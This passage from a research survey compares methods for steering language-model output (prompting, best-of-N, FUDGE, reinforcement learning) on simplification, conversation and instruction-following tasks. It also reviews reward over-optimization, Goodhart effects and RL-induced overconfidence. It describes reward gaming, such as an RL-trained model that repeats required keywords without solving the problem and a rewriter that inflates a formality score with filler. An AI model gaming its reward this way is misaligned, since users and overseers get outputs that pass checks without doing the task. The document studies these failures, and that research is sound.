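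The loop uses a fairly large number of tokens, about 8,800 to 19,600 per accepted passage. The formulas that decide when it stops also determine its hit rate. The result is therefore strong evidence that a program can move a text's score into a target range, but it doesn't show that readers would find the text suitable.

### Choosing from up to 120 simplifications

*Findings of the TSAR 2025 Shared Task on Readability-Controlled Text Simplification* (Alva-Manchego, Stodden and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 20 teams simplified English reading passages to level A2 or B1. A classifier estimated the level of each simplified passage, and another model rated how much of the original meaning the passage kept, with 1 as the best score.

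The winning team generated up to 120 candidates per text with six language models, including GPT-5, then selected among them by level and meaning. Its level error was 0.00 and its meaning score was 0.90. Prompting Llama 3.1 8B once, with detailed level descriptions and examples, gave a level error of 0.59 and a meaning score of 0.79. Selection did better on both measures, but the winning team also used much stronger models.

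One team trained Llama 3.2 1B with rewards for reaching the right level and staying close to the source. The first version of the model had a level error of 0.72 and a meaning score of 0.82. This is weak evidence against RL because the model was small.

A system that replaced difficult words one at a time had the highest meaning score, 0.98, but it missed the requested level by more than any system above, with an error of 1.15. Changing very little is an easy way to avoid side effects, as copying was in the rewriting study.

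A level error of 0.00 is less impressive than it looks, because the experienced teachers who simplified the same passages had an average error of about 0.6 when scored by the same classifier. Alva-Manchego and colleagues attribute the difference to the subjectivity of the levels and the large steps between them. At least one of the other systems with a perfect score used the organizers' classifier to choose its candidates, so it probably matched the classifier's ratings more closely than a teacher would.

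### Tests that use the same model

The most informative comparisons apply different methods to one model. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2025) tested a short prompt, a detailed prompt, best-of-5 sampling and FUDGE on Qwen2.5 72B, which acted as a partner for conversations in Japanese. FUDGE is similar to lookahead but needs less computation, because it uses a small classifier to predict whether a sentence that starts with a given token will end up at the right level, rather than writing continuations. It combines this prediction with the probability the model gives each token.

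Six learners, most of them beginners, had a six-turn conversation with each version and marked the responses they couldn't understand:

| Method | Responses not understood | Words not understood | Naturalness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 60.6% | 17.2% | 5.7 |
| Detailed prompt | 41.7% | 11.0% | 6.5 |
| Best of five | 41.7% | 12.1% | 7.5 |
| FUDGE | 16.7% | 8.0% | 7.3 |

The detailed prompt described the level and included a sample conversation and 100 expressions the learner knew. It helped about as much as best-of-5 sampling. The test was harder for best-of-5 here than in the rewriting study, because the program estimated difficulty from one vocabulary list, while the results depended on what the learners themselves understood.

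FUDGE did best. The learners misunderstood 6 of 36 responses from FUDGE and 15 of 36 from best-of-5, and they found the two methods' responses about equally natural. This result is promising but far from conclusive, because there were only six learners.

The experiment also showed that the ranking can depend on the measure. In simulated conversations, FUDGE ranked first on three automatic measures, but second place differed between them. In the conversations with learners, failure to understand a response as a whole correlated more strongly with the share of words learners marked as not understood (0.78) than with the control error that Malik and colleagues introduced (0.40). Jin and colleagues also found that responses from the prompted versions became harder as the conversation went on, which tests with a single answer can't detect.

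They didn't test RL. Jeong, Park and Yu (2026), in *Right at My Level*, compared RL with prompting and FUDGE on Qwen3 4B, which had to simplify Wikipedia articles for language learners. The reward combined three scores, for easy vocabulary, preserved meaning and coherence, with a small penalty for copying difficult words. These are the results for English at the two easiest levels:

| Model and method | Words at or below the level | Meaning | Coherence |
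|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 28.9% | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B, prompt | 50.4% | 72.3 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, FUDGE | 53.4% | 71.8 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, RL | 66.9% | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| GPT-5.2, prompt | 52.4% | 70.4 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompt | 59.1% | 69.2 | 78.7 |

RL clearly performed best on vocabulary, and the small model trained with it beat much larger models that were only prompted. In Japanese, Korean and Chinese, its lead over its own starting model was even larger at the easiest levels. However, the vocabulary score doesn't penalize text that is too easy, so it can detect miscalibration only when text is too hard.

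RL had mixed side effects. Meaning improved but coherence fell, although both were part of the reward. The fall in coherence is the more trustworthy result, because the final test used different judge models for coherence but the same meaning score the model had trained on. In Russian, meaning also suffered most when the simplification was greatest. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the trained model put 45 of 60 texts at the right level, but similarity to the source fell as the target level got easier, especially for scientific texts.

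FUDGE helped much less here than in the Japanese conversations. Jeong and colleagues had no suitable classifier for all four languages, so their program counted easy words among the last few tokens instead. A method that steers text during writing is probably limited by how well it predicts the finished text.

In Qiu and colleagues' test on health answers, using RL to simplify the text didn't always reduce accuracy. The target was a grade 6 reading level, with as few medical terms as possible. To check accuracy, another model took a multiple-choice quiz using only the generated answer as a reference. Compared with prompting, a version of RL that focused on medical terms lowered quiz accuracy by about 6 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B's answers and raised it by about 5 points for Qwen2.5 7B's, averaged over four kinds of question.

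The models' starting points may explain the difference. Prompting had already brought Llama's average grade close to 6, so RL had little left to correct except the medical terms, and cutting those can lose information. Prompting had made Qwen's answers too easy, at about grade 4.5 on average, and RL raised them to about 5.5, which probably allowed more useful detail. Correcting miscalibration can therefore reduce side effects when the original answers were too simple.

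### Which method won

The table below lists the winners by each study's own measures, and the last column gives the main reason for caution. "Amount" means how close a method came to the requested level. For side effects, the table lists what the researchers measured.

| Study and task | Best on amount | Best on side effects | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, news summaries | Lookahead decoding | Supervised training (informativeness at the easiest level) | The prompted and trained models differed |
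| Malik and colleagues, stories | RL with best of three | Prompted GPT-4, slightly (language quality) | The models differed greatly in size |
| Zhou and colleagues, reading passages | Measure-and-edit loop | No comparison; the loop kept most names, numbers and keywords | The two conditions began from different inputs |
| Alva-Manchego and colleagues, simplification | Selection from many candidates | Word substitution (meaning), which missed the level | Teams used different models |
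| Jin and colleagues, conversation | FUDGE | Best of five, just ahead of FUDGE (naturalness) | Only six learners took part |
| Jeong and colleagues, simplification | RL | RL on meaning, prompting on coherence | The meaning score was also part of the reward |
| Qiu and colleagues, health answers | RL | Prompting for Llama, RL for Qwen (accuracy) | A model's quiz answers stood in for accuracy |

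## What happens to qualities the score leaves out?

Selection and training improve what the score measures but can damage qualities it leaves out. Several of the studies above could easily miss such damage because they graded a method with the same score it had optimized. Ribeiro and colleagues discovered how much information their simplest summaries had lost only because they also asked people to rate the summaries.

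The rewriting study has this weakness too, since steering error is both its RL reward and its main result. Testing on new source texts guards against memorization of the training texts, but it can't reveal a flaw in the formula, because the same flaw affects the scores on every text. For example, the formula counts the filler phrases in the trained rewriter's output as progress on formality.

Whether best-of-N sampling harms an unmeasured quality depends on how that quality varies among the drafts. If high-scoring drafts are as accurate as the rest, choosing them leaves accuracy unchanged on average. If they tend to be less accurate, more drafts do more damage. When both quantities are normally distributed, the expected change is

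change in the unmeasured quality = ρ × *z*

Here ρ is the correlation between the score and the quality, and *z* is how far the chosen draft's score is above average, in standard deviations. The best of four drafts scores about 1 standard deviation above average, and the best of 128 about 2.6. If the correlation between the score and accuracy is −0.3, accuracy falls by 0.3 standard deviations with four drafts and by 0.8 with 128.

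RL can do more harm because it can train the model to write texts that the starting model was unlikely to produce. In those texts, the score and the omitted quality may no longer be correlated, even if they were at the start.

### Over-optimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens when the score comes from a reward model, a model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized answers against a proxy, using best-of-N or RL, and checked the results with the gold model.

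The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Two formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-N: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

RL: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

*R* is the improvement in the gold score over the starting model. The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and starting distributions. α sets how fast the gold score improves early on, and β sets how strongly further optimization counteracts that gain. Both depend on the method and the proxy.

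The best-of-N curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, or about 150 drafts. The RL curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at about *d* = 2.7, and by *d* = 7.4 the model is no better than at the start. Someone watching only the proxy's score would see it rise steadily throughout.

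Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The RL formula is less reliable near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

Larger proxies and more training data reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Using a larger model to write the answers didn't help in the same way. A model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

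RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, they looked more alike. RL began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores than best-of-N, but its gold score peaked higher.

### Why the true score turns down

Gao and colleagues relate their results to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The simplest version involves only noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0. Then

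expected true score = proxy score × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

If the true score and the noise have equal variance, only half of any improvement in the proxy score reflects improvement in the true score. The true score still rises, so this kind of noise can't explain a fall in it.

The fall probably comes from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. A readability formula could fail in a similar way if a model kept adding filler to its sentences.

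These curves come from GPT-3 models and a simulated judge, so the exact numbers don't apply to rewriting. A readability formula also has no random labelling errors, though its scores can still differ from a reader's judgment.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL formula also fits methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't remove overoptimization and may have made it worse.

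*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) relates the best achievable result to the amount of training data. Performance grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the limit on KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, moving further from the starting model brings no benefit. More data raises the ceiling, but slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises it by about 12%. The formula fits both best-of-N and a second method that reweights the model's distribution, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters.

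### Remedies for over-optimization

RL usually includes a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score at any given distance from the starting model was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Another remedy is to pause, collect fresh ratings of the model's current answers, and train a new proxy. If the total distance *d* is split into *k* equal rounds and the curve's constants stay the same, the formula predicts an extra gain of β*d* log *k*. With β = 0.5 and *d* = 2.7, four rounds would add about 1.9 to a gold score that would otherwise be 1.4. Gao and colleagues derived this gain from the curve but did not test it, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

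For best-of-N, Ichihara and colleagues study ways to penalize unusual drafts. One version chooses the draft with the highest

reward + β × log-probability under the reference model

so a draft needs a larger reward to win if the reference model considers it unlikely. Another version subtracts the draft's average difference in meaning from the other drafts. In theory, penalties of this kind protect against the worst case within a limited set of errors in the reward, although the proof applies to a variant that chooses at random among the drafts. A simpler penalty based on length did as well as the earlier versions or better.

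These penalties could be a poor fit for steering. If a user asks for text that is harder to read but less formal, the right draft will be unusual, and a penalty on unusual drafts would tend to remove it.

### Training on instructions that a program can check

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench because many models had learned to do well on the 25 types of instruction in IFEval without getting much better at others. IFBench has 300 prompts and 58 new types of instruction, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions.

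They also wrote 29 types of constraint for training, separate from those in the test, and combined them with the types from IFEval. Each training prompt was an ordinary task with one or more constraints attached. The model wrote 16 answers per prompt, a program checked which constraints each answer met, and GRPO made the successful answers more likely.

The main experiment used Tülu 3 8B, an open model based on Llama 3.1 8B that had already learned from examples and pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Pyatkin and colleagues measured the general quality of its answers with AlpacaEval 2, a test with open-ended instructions:

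| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| RL, constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| RL, mixed reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training only on constraints worked well even on types of constraint the model had never practised, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell by more than a third. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the effect on other tests as slight. That description doesn't fit the AlpacaEval result, but it is fair for school mathematics, where accuracy fell from 84.3% to 83.2%, and for general knowledge, where it fell from 68.7% to 66.4%.

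In one extreme case, the prompt was a word problem about the price of flowers, with instructions to include certain keywords and write at least 972 words. The answer printed in the paper repeats the keywords in bold over and over without working on the problem.

Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate answers to the test prompts without showing it the constraints. It rated the answers from before RL higher. This comparison is harder to interpret, since some constraints unavoidably make an answer worse. A tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word will look strange to a judge that isn't shown the rule. AlpacaEval is better evidence of harm because its prompts don't use this set of constraints.

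The mixed reward adds a general reward model's opinion of the answer. If *V* is the reward for meeting the constraints, the final reward is

- *V* + 1 if *V* is above 0 and the reward model's score is above 7
- *V* − 0.5 if *V* is above 0 and the reward model's score is 7 or lower
- *V* if *V* is 0 or lower

Suppose an answer that meets the constraint earns 1 before adjusting for quality. After the adjustment, a good answer earns 2 and a poor one earns 0.5, but an answer that misses the constraint earns 0 however good it is. Quality affects the score only if an answer at least partly meets the constraints.

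This recovered 10.3 of the 12.2 points lost on AlpacaEval but kept only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. The smaller gain may be partly due to less training, because this run lasted 1,100 steps with eight answers per prompt, while the others typically lasted 2,000 steps with 16. A reward model is also a proxy, so longer training could over-optimize it.

One version of IFBench is close to the rewriting task: the model must revise an earlier answer to meet a new constraint. The program checks only the constraint, so a revision that drops half the original content can still pass.

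IFBench was still in use in August 2026. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) combines it with FollowBench, where a model judges whether answers meet constraints on style and content that a program can't check. This covers a wider range of instructions, but the score still measures whether an answer follows them, not how good it is otherwise.

### Does post-training make models harder to steer?

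Post-training as a whole (all the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant) could also damage steerability. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested how well models adapt to new information in the prompt. For instance, a prompt might include one person's answers to several survey questions, and the model has to predict that person's next answer. General knowledge isn't enough, because the model must move away from the most common answer towards the individual's.

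They collected more than 90 such tasks from over 40 sources and compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. To make the comparison fair, they tried three prompt formats with each tuned version and kept the best result.

Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, which is close to what the models had been trained for. On ordinary tests of ability that used the same kind of prompt, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The loss was therefore specific to tasks that require adapting to new information.

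Accuracy often fell only slightly, while the probabilities changed much more. On individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4%, but the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to people's actual answers, calculated from the published losses, fell from about 22% to 1.7%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the rewriting study's RL experiment, this mean fell only from about 21% to 17%.

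Tuning also reduced variety, which matters for best-of-N. On 22 tasks with many valid answers, each model wrote 100 answers from a description alone. The tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen produced only five or six different valid answers on average, while the tuned version of Llama produced 24.

Spectrum tuning, the proposed remedy, starts from the base model. Each training text describes a task, then gives many example outputs in random order, and the model learns to predict only the outputs. For the first output, it has to spread its probability over everything that fits the description, and for later ones, adapt to the examples so far. The resulting models wrote 32 to 41 different valid answers on average. On new tasks, they usually matched the base model's ability to adapt and sometimes exceeded it.

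A base model would not necessarily be better at rewriting. When given a description alone, base models produced valid answers less than 20% of the time, compared with over 70% for tuned models. Spectrum-tuned models also often ignored precise requests such as "in five words". Post-training seems to make models much better at following explicit instructions but somewhat worse at picking up a pattern from examples, which is what a user relies on when they paste in old emails and ask for a text to "sound more like me".

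The study can't show how much of the loss is due to RL, because it compares the developers' finished models, which had also gone through other kinds of training. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may create strong expectations that examples can't easily override, or may focus too heavily on tasks with one right answer.

### What RL does to stated confidence

An ordinary reward also leaves out stated confidence. Calibration here means a match between confidence and accuracy, as is usual in machine learning. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. A perfect score is 0.

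The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess scores as high as a well-founded answer, and a confident mistake scores no lower than an admission of uncertainty. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with this reward, and its average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to over 0.98. A version of calibration error that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the model's reasoning had improved.

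Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added confidence to the reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and earns

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Claiming certainty scores 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, which averages 0.20. Stating 60% averages 0.36, the highest possible for that answer. A model that states its true chance of being right, *p*, averages *p*², so it also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

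With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect result by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. A logarithmic penalty, another standard choice, can cause the same problem even when combined with the reward for correctness. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would score −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence, would score 0.

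Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, often removing paragraphs needed for the answer so that the model would face real uncertainty. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions:

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
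| Ordinary RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RL with confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, ordinary RL reduced calibration error, but only because the model gave more correct answers. With 63% accuracy, its error of 0.37 is what a model would get by claiming 100% confidence in every answer. Its results on the other tests fit the same pattern, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The confidence reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy, but the error on other tests was still large, at 0.21.

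In this experiment, as with side effects in rewriting, changing the prompt helped much less than adding the missing quality to the reward. Asking the ordinary RL model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence reward had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis.

Better confidence estimates can help with choosing among several answers. Damani and colleagues sampled repeatedly from the model trained with the confidence reward, and found that weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence was more accurate than an ordinary vote.

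Researchers disagree about whether the combined reward forces a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. Damani and colleagues prove that its best possible solution is both accurate and calibrated. Ma and colleagues argue that training may not reach that solution easily, because in an overconfident model the changes that raise accuracy tend to work against those that reduce calibration error. They reward the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, and train the model on each part of the text using only that part's reward. The confidence target is based partly on how often the model's other answers to the question were right, which is less noisy than a single result.

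Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, this reduced Qwen3 8B's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 while matching ordinary RL on accuracy. It was also 4.3% more accurate than Damani and colleagues' method. Both results may hold, since a reward can have the right optimum and still be hard to optimize.

Later papers find further limits. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that rewards designed to favour overconfidence or underconfidence tend to produce it, so the design of the reward matters as well as whether there is one. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), models' stated confidence clusters around a few values that right and wrong answers share, even after training with either of the two remedies. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points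 to a likely reason. RL learns only from the confidence values the model samples, so if a model almost never outputs "35%", training has few chances to reinforce it. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* proposes training a numerical readout of confidence directly instead of having the model write it as text.

### Testing for wider damage

No reward can include every quality, so researchers also need tests for damage to the qualities it leaves out. SteerScope, the suite introduced in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, has eleven such measures. They cover fluency, relevance to the instruction, language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following (IFEval), two kinds of social bias, truthfulness, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones.

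The suite compares 23 methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Most of the methods act on the model's internal activations, but the suite also includes two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning on examples. It doesn't test best-of-N sampling or RL, so of the three methods in the rewriting study, it offers direct evidence only about prompting.

The steering task is to work a given concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model rates how clearly the concept appears, from 0 to 2, and rates relevance and fluency on the same scale. These are the results for the larger model on English prompts:

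| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a model for each concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| Fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| A-PSR, the strongest activation method on the concept | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The tailored prompt caused very little damage. The fixed prompt produced a stronger effect but made answers much less relevant, probably because it contains an instruction to include the concept even if the result makes no sense. Both kinds of fine-tuning did worse than the tailored prompt on all three measures, although full fine-tuning covered only 15 concepts instead of 50.

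No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than the tailored prompt without causing more damage, averaged across all eleven measures. This held for nearly all of a million random weightings of the measures. But the average can hide trade-offs, because an improvement on one measure can offset a loss on another.

These results favour prompting more than the rewriting study does, but it is easier to specify a concept in a prompt than to specify an amount. The suite also measures how strongly the concept appears, not whether it appears in the requested amount, so a method could score well and still be badly miscalibrated.

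Side effects also tended to be larger when the prompts were not in English. On the smaller model, the researchers tested 13 methods with prompts in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The concept was usually about as clear in the other languages as in English, but relevance fell more for 11 of the methods and fluency fell more for 9. The loss of relevance rose from 0.11 to 0.20 for the tailored prompt and from 0.30 to 0.47 for low-rank fine-tuning.
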